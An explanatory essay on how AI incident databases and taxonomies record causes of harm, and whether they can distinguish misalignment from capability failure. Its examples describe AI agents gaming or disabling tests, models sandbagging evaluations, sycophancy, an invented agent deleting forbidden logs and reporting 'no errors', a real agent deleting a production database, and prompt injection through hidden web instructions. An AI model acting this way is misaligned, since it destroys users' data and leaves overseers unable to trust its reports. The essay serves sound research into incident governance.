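# How AI incident databases code the causes of failure, and whether they can record misalignment

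## What incident databases record and what misalignment means

An AI incident database collects public reports of events in which an AI system contributed to harm, with labels that let people search and count those events. Most labels cover who built the system, who ran it, who was harmed and what kind of harm followed. Some cover why the system behaved as it did. These labels interest researchers who study misalignment, which roughly means AI systems competently pursuing aims their developers or users did not intend. They want to know whether and how often this happens outside laboratories, and incident databases are an obvious place to look.

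### The origin of the AI Incident Database

The idea of an AI incident database came from aviation, where investigators file each crash and near-crash in a shared archive with flight data, weather, aircraft type and a written narrative. McGregor (2021), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, attributes an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 partly to this practice. In aviation, an event is called an "accident" only if it involves substantial damage or loss of life. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an "incident" because it raises the risk of an accident without causing one.

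McGregor's second model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, used in computer security. It gives every publicly known software flaw a number, so people at different companies can be sure they mean the same flaw.

He built the AI Incident Database (AIID) with the Partnership on AI, a body funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and civil-society groups. The database's launch announcement, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, thanks Catherine Olsson, Roman Yampolskiy, Charlie Pownall and others for the informal lists of AI failures that became the first entries. The database started with about 1,000 documents. By 2024 it held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 documents, according to its editors' paper *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

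Unlike an air-crash investigator, who has the flight recorder, an AIID editor usually has to rely on press articles, court filings and whatever the company chose to publish. Early on, the entry for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes held 18 documents whose authors disagreed about how far the technology or the people were to blame. McGregor chose to keep such disagreements in the database. One incident can hold many documents, and any organisation can attach its own classification scheme, or taxonomy, without agreeing with anybody else's. He also had a practical reason, which was that the Partnership's members often held opposite views.

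### How a news report becomes a labelled record

In the AIID, a report is a source document, usually a news article, and an incident is the event that one or more reports describe. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how editors process submissions. Someone first submits an article with its web address, author, dates and full text. An editor checks it against the database's rules on harm and AI involvement, then searches for an existing record of the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the article to it. If not, the editor opens a new incident with its own number, writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and fills in four fields: the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved.

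Coders may then add labels from one of the taxonomies. A coder can be a person or a language model.

Some reports describe a danger that has not yet led to an incident, such as a paper showing that a type of model is open to a theoretical attack. The AIID files these as issues, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs its own monitor, calls them hazards. The AIID counts some near misses as incidents, whereas the OECD's definition of an incident requires that harm has occurred.

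None of the AIID's four basic fields records why the system behaved as it did. Only some taxonomies have a cause field, meaning one that records this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sorts the main taxonomies into those that classify the harm and those that classify the reason for it, and notes that nobody has applied any of them to the whole AIID.

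The editors are cautious about causes. Atherton and McGregor advise leaving the editor's own reading of intent out of descriptions, and they warn researchers not to treat an incident title as a finding of technical causation. They offer "failure" as one way of looking at incidents, alongside misuse and security. They define a failure as a harmful output, omission or action that runs contrary to the intended task or to reasonable expectations. Because this definition depends on what people expected, it covers both a system that could not do its task and one that skilfully did something else.

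### Capability failure and misalignment

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both kinds of failure in one simulated agent. The researchers rewarded the agent for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed from episode to episode, and gave it a partner bot that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow the partner. In one test the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This is a capability failure, which happens when a system cannot do the task.

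In another test, they replaced the partner with a bot that always took the wrong order. The agent followed the bot past every obstacle and collected penalty after penalty, although it could see the penalties. Its skills were intact, but it now used them for a different aim, which was to follow the partner. This is misalignment, meaning behaviour that is directed at an aim other than the one developers or users intended and is competent enough to serve that aim. An incompetent agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored zero or one, while this one finished well below zero.

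Their formal test has two conditions. First, the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little prompting or fine-tuning would quickly get it to do the task well. Second, its behaviour must fit some other task that it performs well, and must not fit the intended one. The model need not represent a goal or have a "desire" to pursue it. Applying the test requires access to the model, which a coder working from newspaper reports does not have.

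In that experiment the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong lesson from it. Misalignment can also begin with a faulty reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, without improving the answers. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward, as when a coding agent skips the unit tests it was supposed to pass.

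Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, as when a chatbot tells an investor that a poor plan is sound because he clearly hopes it is. The usual explanation is training, since people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. It is less clear whether sycophancy counts as pursuing an aim, because flattery can be only a habit of phrasing.

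*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, so pursuing such goals openly does not count. One of its examples comes from experiments in which models did worse on tests where a high score would have made their deployment less likely, which could be read as deliberate underperformance.

The difference between the two basic failures matters because a remedy for one can worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by predicting the effects of its actions. Better predictions should reduce its capability failures, but if the part that scores outcomes is biased, they also make the system more competent at reaching the wrong ones. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that an agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong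 goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent may just stop doing anything useful. A count of incidents that mixes the two failures would be a poor guide to whether more capable models will make things better or worse.

### "Unintended" and "goal-directed"

An event can be both unintended and goal-directed, and much confusion in this area comes from treating these two words as opposites. An event is unintended if some person did not want it to happen. It is goal-directed if the system adjusted its behaviour to obstacles so as to bring about a particular outcome, whether or not the system is conscious.

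| | Behaviour directed at an outcome | Behaviour not directed at an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **The user wanted it** | An agent works its way round a network's defences because a hacker told it to break in | An image generator produces the fake photograph that a fraudster asked for |
| **The user did not want it** | A coding agent that should repair a program disables the tests the program keeps failing | A chatbot invents a court ruling in reply to a lawyer's question |

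Capability failures mostly belong in the bottom right cell and misalignment in the bottom left. A coder who finds only the word "unintended" in a record cannot tell which of these cells the incident belongs in.

The table simplifies in at least two ways. First, it covers only the user's intentions. The developer presumably did not want the hacker's break-in, so "unintended" should always specify by whom. Second, the bottom left cell combines two kinds of case. The agent that disabled the tests may have been pursuing an aim of its own, or pursuing the user's aim by means the user would have forbidden. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents disagreed about such cases. One held that a subtask a system sets itself in order to achieve a human's goal is still the AI's goal, and can still conflict with a human one. Another attributed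 the harm to human values imprinted on the model and denied that the AI had goals at all.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew. They call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. An agent that overloads a power line without any information that the line needs maintenance has therefore made a mistake. They use "knowingly" very broadly and include biases that a model has learned as a kind of instinct. This test is probably harder for incident coders to apply than a test of behaviour, because news reports seldom contain evidence of what a model knew.

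Even a system's behaviour may not show whether it is misaligned or incompetent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) discusses an image classifier that learned from its training data to call a tumour malignant if a ruler appeared in the picture. One can describe it as competent at the wrong task, but for a clinic using it on more varied images, it is a bad classifier.

Repetition can help. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models on the same tasks many times, with at least 30 samples per question in most settings, and split the errors in two:

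error = bias² + variance

One study divides models' errors into bias, the part that recurs from run to run, and variance, the part that changes between runs. It interprets errors that are mostly bias as consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and errors that are mostly variance as closer to an industrial accident. The share due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, both well behind today's, so the trend may not hold for current systems. Consistent errors also don't necessarily indicate a wrong objective, because a model that lacks a piece of knowledge will make the same mistake every time. An incident record typically describes a single run, so a coder can't measure variance from it.

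### Three levels of cause

An event can have several correct explanations, even when nobody disputes the facts, because causes lie at different levels. One level is the observed behaviour, which covers what the system did at each step and where it went wrong. Another is the deployment, which includes the permissions people gave the system, the instructions they wrote and the oversight they kept. The last is the training, which includes the data, reward signal and procedure that produced the model.

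Aviation has long used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which traces an accident from the pilot's unsafe act back through the conditions and supervision behind it to the organisation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this approach to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers or code. It distinguishes cognitive errors, contextual factors and system factors. For example, an agent might send private data to a stranger because a web page contains hidden instructions. The agent fails to tell those instructions from its user's (cognitive), the page is malicious (contextual), and the surrounding software does not filter what the agent reads (system). All three causes apply at once, and each needs a different fix.

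Their boundaries differ slightly from those of the levels above, since they group a developer's standing instructions to the model with its training. The breadth of their "cognitive error" category matters more for misalignment. It covers both an agent that overlooks crucial information and one that tries to manipulate a customer into buying a product when it should be finding one that suits him. A coder who recorded only "cognitive error" would merge the two failures that Shah and Varma's experiment separated.

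### An invented example

In an invented case, a small accounting firm gives an AI agent access to its file server and asks it to clear out old files and fix the errors in the nightly backup check. By morning 400 client files are gone, and the agent's summary reads "clean-up complete, no errors". A local paper runs the headline "AI agent wipes accounting firm's client records". At least four explanations fit these events.

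- The agent misread the instruction. The firm meant superseded drafts by "old files", and the agent deleted everything last edited before January.
- It lacked the skill. It picked out the right drafts, then wrote a faulty command that deleted the folder above them.
- It took a rewarded shortcut. Training had rewarded it for making error messages disappear, and the backup check stopped reporting errors once the files that caused them no longer existed.
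- It had a concealed aim. Among the files were logs of earlier actions that the firm had forbidden, and the agent deleted the folder to remove them and passed this off as routine.

All four cases would look the same in the AIID's basic fields, with the same developer, deployer, harmed party and system. Most coders would blame the deployment, and they would be right, because in each case the firm let an agent delete client files without asking a person first. That answer is useful to the firm, but it doesn't show whether the developer has a misalignment problem.

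The misreading is hard to distinguish from misalignment because, to an outside observer, the agent competently pursued an aim that nobody had given it. The natural check is to reword the request and run the task again. If the deletions stop, the wording was probably at fault. Checking the other explanations would require the command itself, the training reward, or the agent's logs and written reasoning to compare with its cheerful summary. Press reports are unlikely to include any of this evidence, though how much they can show about causes is disputed.

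People who build and use incident databases have responded to this difficulty in five main ways. Some record the harm and leave the cause largely alone, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology does in its taxonomy for the AIID. Others infer technical causes from public reports and mark their confidence in each, as in the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy. The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy codes whether a human or an AI caused the harm, and whether they did so intentionally. The Loss of Control Observatory codes the behaviour itself, looking for actions that resemble scheming. Still others think that the decisive causes lie in training, and that only developers' own reports can reveal them.

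## Recording harm rather than cause: the AI Incident Database and CSET

People outside a company can often establish that an AI system contributed to a harm, but seldom why it behaved as it did. The argument for recording harm and leaving cause to investigators is based on this difference.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes a case from Arkansas, where an algorithm used a health questionnaire to set how many hours of home care people with disabilities received. After the state introduced it, many people lost hours although their health had not changed since the previous year. The cause was software that mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. Someone classifying the incident from early press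 reports could have recorded the lost hours correctly, but would have had to guess whether a programming error, a poor questionnaire or a deliberate budget cut had caused the loss.

Car crashes raise the same problem. Investigators at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found many crashes in which driver-assistance software returned control to the driver less than one second before impact. Without that finding, a coder might well have blamed the driver.

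Paeth and colleagues add that nobody can establish some facts, because an operator's logs may be too sparse or someone may have destroyed them. Calling an AI system the cause of a harm also implies that the harm would not have happened without it, which no document can fully settle. On this view, editors should record what happened and keep the documents together, so that someone with access to the system can look for the cause.

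### How the AIID admits an incident

The AIID largely follows this approach. The second version of its editors' guide, from October 2026, opens with the governing principle that the database records publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm, and that its editors do not rule on every factual claim. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to make this clear in their wording, but to state plainly what the sources establish.

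An editor asks five questions to decide whether a report describes an incident:

- Is there a specific event, and not just a general risk or trend?
- Does the source establish that some AI system was involved, even if nobody knows the exact model?
- Did the AI system help to produce the harmful event?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss, that went beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essentials, and can the editor express any remaining doubt without speculating?

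For the third question, Atherton and McGregor suggest a "but-for" test. The editor asks whether this particular harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. If so, the system is not implicated. A company that leaks employee data through ordinary access controls has not had an AI incident, even if it collected the data to train an AI model.

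Under the but-for test, a system can be "implicated" without being the main cause and without proof of a technical defect. In the invented case of the accounting firm, the client files would still exist if the firm had not given the agent access to them, so the agent is implicated. An editor can reach that answer without knowing which of the four explanations is correct.

The fourth question affects how much evidence of misalignment the database records. Atherton and McGregor count a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. It is a near miss if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because that safeguard is part of the system. By the same rule, if an agent tried to delete logs it was forbidden to delete and its developer's built-in monitor stopped it, the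 attempt would probably not become an incident. The guide also excludes most failures that stay inside testing. Some useful evidence about what systems aim at is therefore excluded before anyone labels the incidents.

Once an event is in the database, editors can view it through three lenses, which may overlap. Misuse covers cases where a person intentionally used AI to cause harm, such as by making a deepfake for a scam. Security covers attacks on AI systems and unsafe permissions, as when someone manipulates a support chatbot into handing over control of an account. Failure covers systems that depart from their task or from what people expected, such as a drafting tool that invents legal authorities that end up in a court filing.

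Misalignment has no lens of its own, so it falls under failure. Because the accounting firm wanted its client files kept, its agent's deletion of the folder counts as a failure whether the agent used a clumsy command or was trying to get rid of incriminating logs.

### Motives and unproven claims

Atherton and McGregor keep guesses about motive out of descriptions, along with any technical claim that the sources do not establish. How firmly an editor may write depends on who has said what. For an allegation in the press or a pending lawsuit, the editor writes "reportedly" or "allegedly". If a company admits the event, the editor states the event directly but stays cautious about any disputed cause. If a regulator or court has made a formal finding, the editor can report it and name the body. If a case is settled without an admission, the editor still calls the wrongdoing "alleged".

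In the accounting firm case, an editor would write that an AI agent reportedly deleted 400 client files and that its summary listed no errors. The editor would not write that the agent was trying to hide the deletions unless a source had established this. If the developer later published an investigation showing it, the editor could add the finding to the description. The rules permit a well-documented cause only in prose, so a researcher who wanted to count such cases would have to read the descriptions one by one.

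Editors also have to revise a record when later reporting undercuts it. If nobody can still support the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify or remove the incident. A database that confidently stated a cause for every event would presumably need many more corrections.

Even so, the AIID can't avoid causes altogether. An event counts as a "variant" of an earlier incident if it involves the same system, similar harm and substantially similar causative factors. If the same agent deleted files at a second firm, an editor would have to judge whether the two deletions happened for similar reasons before calling the second a variant. Atherton and McGregor recommend a looser "related incident" link if the mechanisms differ substantially or if the system in either event is unknown. That default is sensible, but editors still make some causal comparisons that no field records.

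### CSET's first taxonomy

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, began with a cause field and later did without one. It created its first taxonomy for the AIID in 2021 and applied it to 100 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives the following values for "causative factors within AI system":

| Value | Meaning | Incidents |
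|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer, operator or others | 45 |
| Robustness | The system operated unsafely because of its environment or inputs, or changes in them | 35 |
| Assurance | People could not adequately monitor or control the system while it ran | 16 |
| Unknown/unclear | – | 22 |

The labels add up to 118, so some incidents have more than one.

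"Specification" comes closest to misalignment, but its definition is too broad for the 45 incidents to serve as an early count of misalignment. A chatbot that invents a court ruling probably shows a capability failure, while a coding agent that disables the tests it was supposed to pass may be misaligned. Both fit "specification" because neither does what its designer truly intended.

Misalignment can also fall under the other two values. The simulated agent that learned to follow its partner failed when researchers swapped the partner for one that went in the wrong order. That was a change in its environment, so a coder could reasonably choose "robustness". An agent that evaded monitoring would fit "assurance". These counts can't be combined to estimate misalignment, because each value can include both misalignment and other failures.

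A separate field covered intent. Coders marked 72 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and 4 as "deliberate or expected". An accident was harm that arose because the system acted unexpectedly. "Deliberate or expected" meant that the system acted more or less as at least one person or organisation responsible for it expected. Under these definitions, harm from a system that skilfully pursued an aim nobody had given it would count as an accident, since the people responsible for the system did not expect it to do this.

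### The second edition turns to harm

After about a year of coding incidents, CSET rebuilt its approach around harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines AI harm by four elements: an entity, such as a person, company or place; a harm event or potential harm that the entity experiences; an AI system; and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

CSET divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe and verify it. In CSET's version for the AIID, this covers physical injury (even scraped skin), financial loss and physical damage. Intangible harm usually cannot be observed directly. CSET tracked three kinds of it for the AIID: harmful content such as misinformation, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms.

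The division was meant to make coding more consistent. People with different backgrounds mostly agree on whether someone broke an arm, but they disagree more about intangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and so failed to film the match. Some people would call that a disappointment for the fans, and others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

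For tangible harm, coders also recorded whether the harm occurred and, if not, how close it came to occurring. When a self-driving car fails to recognise a red light, the result is a harm event if the car injures a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, and a potential harm that was not imminent if the junction is empty. CSET did not attempt these distinctions for intangible harm, partly because the reports often lacked the necessary detail.

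The direct link works much like the AIID's but-for test. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. In Delhi in 2017, a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as AI harm, because the train's AI functions had nothing to do with the crash. They do count a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian after its software struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised her too late. Coding harm therefore requires some knowledge of causes, since a coder who had not heard about the brakes might have decided the Delhi case differently.

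Beyond that link, Hoffmann and Frase deliberately leave undefined how the AI is involved. They point out that many harms require no failure, because a user can do damage with a working system, and a system that functions as expected can still hurt the people it affects. This is a good reason not to force every incident into a list of technical failures, but it may not justify having no cause field, which could include "no failure" as a value.

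The coders' form, shown on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, has no equivalent of the old causative factors. Coders answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether they can link the technology "directly and clearly" to the outcome. They also record the level of human oversight, which helps identify causes in how the system was deployed. A free-text field covers technical methods, with a warning that coders will probably lack this information and should then enter "unclear". The only question about intent is whether someone developed or deployed the AI to do the harm and, if so, whether the reported harm was the expected one.

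Two annotators classified each incident independently. CSET then had the labels peer-reviewed and checked a random selection before publication, which reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it. Paeth and colleagues report that 214 incidents had labels under this edition by 2024. They describe the framework as an illustration of what annotation can do, not as an attempt to solve the AIID's own labelling problems. In October 2025 Hoffmann put the number of coded incidents at "more than 200", although the database had by then passed 1,200. CSET had therefore probably stopped or nearly stopped coding by late 2024, leaving fewer than one in five of the incidents in the 2025 database covered. The coded incidents were not a random sample, so their proportions do not describe the database as a whole.

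### Six mechanisms and whose intention counts

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, CSET returned to how harm comes about. Hoffmann reviewed the coded incidents and looked at what she calls the chain of harm, the events between a system's deployment and the damage. She found six recurring mechanisms and divided them by whether anyone intended the harm.

Three of the mechanisms are intentional. In harm by design, the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that makes fake nude images of real people. In misuse, a user deliberately uses a system to do harm its developer did not intend, as when members of the forum 4chan used a commercial voice generator to produce hateful imitations of celebrities. The third is an attack on the AI system itself, often to get round its safeguards.

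The other three are unintentional. AI failures include errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. Failures of human oversight occur when people who should have caught a problem let it through. In Britain, software that checked immigrants' English tests for cheating flagged 97% of the recordings. Human reviewers then declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas as a result. Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended but causes harm where it is used. For example, Starbucks used a scheduling algorithm that matched shifts to predicted customer numbers, which left staff with erratic hours and incomes.

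To check the scheme, Hoffmann applied it to a random sample of 200 AIID incidents, allowing more than one mechanism for each. AI failure was the most common, with 89 incidents. In 48 others, she could not tell harm by design from misuse because the reports lacked enough detail about the system. She acknowledges that intention is a matter of degree and that many cases involve negligence or recklessness. In borderline cases, she assumes the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence of intent.

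This scheme has no category for harm that comes from an AI system's own aim. Every intentional mechanism requires a developer, user or attacker who means harm. If a system pursued its own aim against the wishes of all three, the harm would count as unintentional and would most likely go under AI failures. Hoffmann puts an incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly threatened users in that category, along with biased images and an unfounded rumour about Donald Trump's dentures. The incident would get the same label whether the chatbot was only imitating angry text or was making threats to get users to stop doing something.

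The split is defensible because Hoffmann wants to help policymakers decide whom to act on, and they can prosecute an attacker or regulate a developer but can't do either to a chatbot. The categories work less well for explaining why systems go wrong. Hoffmann takes the 89 failures to suggest that organisations keep deploying AI for tasks it cannot yet reliably perform. Lack of capability may well explain most of the failures, but the category can't establish this because it would also include systems that competently pursued the wrong aim.

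Misalignment could also go unnoticed in cases of integration harm. The Starbucks algorithm is not a clear case of misalignment, because it served the company's aim of saving money. But if a developer wanted fair and efficient schedules and trained a system on a measure that rewarded only low cost, the system would be pursuing an aim the developer had not intended. To an outsider, it would look just like the Starbucks algorithm.

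The accounting firm's case shows that the labels depend little on the explanation. The table below gives the labels a coder would probably choose if he somehow knew which of two explanations was correct.

| Scheme and field | The agent wrote a faulty command | The agent deleted the folder to remove forbidden logs |
|---|---|---|
| AIID lens | Failure | Failure |
| First CSET taxonomy: cause | Specification | Specification, perhaps also assurance |
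| First CSET taxonomy: intent | Accident | Accident |
| Second CSET taxonomy: link to the technology | Yes | Yes |
| Second CSET taxonomy: built or deployed to do the harm | No | No |
| Hoffmann's mechanism | AI failure | AI failure |

To separate these cases, a coder would therefore need both more evidence and a label that the existing schemes do not have.

### Can records of harm warn of a new cause?

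The main objection to harm-only records is that a new cause may at first produce familiar harms. If AI agents began deleting files to hide their own actions, a database of harms would show more lost data, just as it would if more firms had started using careless agents. By the time the pattern of harm looked unusual, the new cause might be widespread.

Hoffmann argues that incident reports help people spot emerging risks. This seems right for new kinds of harm. For example, incidents involving pornographic deepfakes surged as the apps became easier to get, and anyone reading the records could see both the harm and the tool. She also concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a model is, since simple, single-purpose systems have done a great deal of damage. This is a useful correction for policymakers who look only at the largest models. But the finding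 covers all harms together, and it would hold even if a small, growing share came from capable systems pursuing the wrong aims.

Those who favour recording only harm reply that a wrong cause is worse than none. Once a database includes a label, people filter by it, count it and quote the total without reading the underlying reports. Somebody could easily cite the 45 "specification" incidents as 45 cases of misalignment. A wrong label can also lead to the wrong fix. If coders attribute the deleted files to lack of skill, the developer may train a more skilful agent, which won't help if the agent was hiding something. Leaving out the label at least keeps the cause an open question, and the AIID keeps the original reports for later investigators to read. Atherton and McGregor treat copying an article into the database as preserving evidence, and they forbid editors to summarise or "improve"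 its text.

This reply is convincing if the field forces coders to guess, but less so if they can answer "unknown", as they could in CSET's first taxonomy. Coders gave that answer for only 22 of the 100 incidents, although Hoffmann and Frase say that reports in the AIID often lack technical detail about the system. Either the coders were too ready to name a cause, or the definitions were so loose that naming one took little evidence. In both cases the remedy would be to tighten the definitions rather than abandon the field. Paeth and colleagues similarly note that uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity, and they favour methods that let coders work with it openly.

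The reply also depends on someone eventually investigating. In Arkansas that took a lawsuit, and a federal agency investigated the car crashes. Most AI incidents probably get neither. Hoffmann therefore wants governments to make incident reporting mandatory and to collect detailed information about the systems involved. This would help, but Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even with mandatory reporting, because operators may not have logged enough and someone may have destroyed the logs. An investigator checking whether the accounting firm's agent had a concealed aim would first ask for the folder that the agent deleted.

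## The OECD monitor's automatic labels for news events

The AIID's editors check every submission, which limits how many events they can record. The OECD instead uses language models to read the news and write the labels. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,000 entries by mid-November 2026.

### A definition that governments can share

The main argument for a common definition in the OECD's *Name it to tame it* is that regulators need the same reference points before they can work together on risks. If each country's regulator counts different events, none of them can learn much from the others' records. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) adds that countries should agree before they set up reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be costly. Governments disagree about what to regulate, so the OECD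 lets each one decide which events to address and how bad an event must be to count as serious.

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, published the definitions after more than 18 months of discussion among experts and officials. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

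- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms, including a near miss. If an AI system tried to delete logs it was forbidden to delete and the developer's own monitor stopped it, the attempt could therefore qualify as a hazard, although the AIID would probably exclude it.

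### "Development, use or malfunction"

"Development, use or malfunction" is the only part of the definition that concerns how an AI system came to be involved in a harm. Perset and Aranda explain the first two terms but leave "malfunction" undefined. Development can cause harm before anyone deploys a system, for example if a company infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary information. Use includes intentional or unintentional misuse, and uses outside the system's intended purpose.

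Misaligned behaviour could fall under any of the three. Suppose the accounting firm's agent deleted the client folder to get rid of incriminating logs. That is a malfunction if the word covers any departure from what the developer intended. In everyday speech, though, a machine malfunctions when it stops working properly, and this agent's abilities were intact. The harm also came from use, because the firm was using the agent at the time. If training gave the agent its aim, the harm came from development too.

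The phrase works well as a rule for admitting events, because misalignment that causes harm will always qualify and nobody has to settle the cause first. But it doesn't help sort those events, because one event can fit several parts of the phrase. An agent that wrote a faulty command malfunctioned while in use, and perhaps had flawed training as well.

### From news articles to a label

In its overview page *AI Incidents*, the OECD describes the monitor as a "reality check" on whether its definitions work in practice. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the process, which runs daily:

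1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events that carry AI-related tags, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". There are about 1,000 of these a day.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reads Event Registry's summary of each event and filters out those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
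3. The same two models classify each article separately, this time from its text. The event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and the metadata from three articles, which the system chooses from different outlets according to how highly each outlet ranks in its country.
5. The system looks for the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one. If o3-mini judges that one of them describes the same event, the system groups them together.

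The OECD's figures for how many incidents and hazards the monitor finds each day vary between about 10 and 30. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are much less capable than today's. The published method may be incomplete, because the monitor's explanations of its labels include categories that the method does not list, such as "complementary information" and "beneficial use".

The OECD illustrates the third step with an event that has three articles. The models have labelled the event an incident based on its summary. They then classify two of the articles as hazards. Hazard is now the most common label, so the event becomes a hazard. If the models had classified none of the articles as an incident or hazard, the event would have been labelled "unrelated" and removed from the monitor.

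This rule guards against a misleading summary, but it counts every article equally, however good its evidence. Suppose a local reporter confirms that the accounting firm lost 400 client files, while two trade magazines mention the case briefly and then discuss what agents with file access might do one day. The monitor could well label the event a hazard, even though the only reporter who spoke to the firm had established the harm. The vote also determines only whether harm occurred, and the monitor has no comparable step for determining why.

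### What the fields record

In April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the entire database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The case resembles the invented one of the accounting firm. In the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the main fields read as follows:

| Field | Monitor's entry |
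|---|---|
| AI principles | Safety; robustness and digital security |
| Industries | Real estate; IT infrastructure and hosting |
| Affected stakeholders | Business; consumers |
| Harm types | Economic/property; reputational |
| Business function | ICT management and information security |
| AI system task | Content generation; goal-driven organisation |

Entries also have a date and often a country, and some have a severity or an autonomy level. None of these fields records a cause. The "AI principles" field names the OECD principles that the event relates to, so the label "safety" does not explain why a system was unsafe.

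Any information about cause is in the generated text. According to the PocketOS summary, the agent "mistakenly deleted" the database after misinterpreting a routine task. The label's explanation instead refers to the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete it, which suggests a choice. Researchers can't filter or count entries by either description.

"Goal-driven organisation" is a type of task, so the label is not evidence of a system's aims. An OECD (2021) presentation used the clearer term "goal-driven optimisation". The label would presumably suit a program that plans delivery routes to meet a goal set by the people who run it.

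The autonomy level is also easy to misread. It describes how people have deployed a system, and its four values depend on what a human does before the system's output takes effect. With "no-action autonomy", the system only supports a person, who then acts. At the low level, a human approves the system's actions. At the medium level, a human supervises and can step in. At the high level, the system acts without human involvement. The monitor has given the high level to both an Israeli cruise missile and Instagram's recommendation algorithm, but the label doesn't imply that either system was pursuing an aim of its own.

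The same model can have different autonomy levels in different products. An OECD (2022) presentation on classifying AI systems warns that for a general-purpose system, nearly all the answers depend on the application. If the accounting firm had required a person to approve each deletion, its agent would have had low autonomy, but any concealed aim would have been the same. A chatbot that only gives advice has the lowest autonomy level, although it may have learned to flatter its users.

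Even this field's labels are sometimes unconvincing. The monitor gave "high-action autonomy" to smart glasses that candidates had allegedly worn to cheat in a South Korean exam, although a person would still have had to write down the answers.

The AIAAIC repository, an independent public collection of incidents involving AI and algorithms, comes a little closer to recording causes. Its compilers tag entries with "issues" such as accuracy, bias or safety. But these tags usually describe what people complained about, so "safety" would fit the PocketOS deletion whatever the cause of the agent's action. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that AIAAIC and the AIID data are hard to combine because the two databases differ so much in structure and detail.

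### Ten entries on one attack

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At least ten entries in the monitor cover the attack, and some of them also cover other events.

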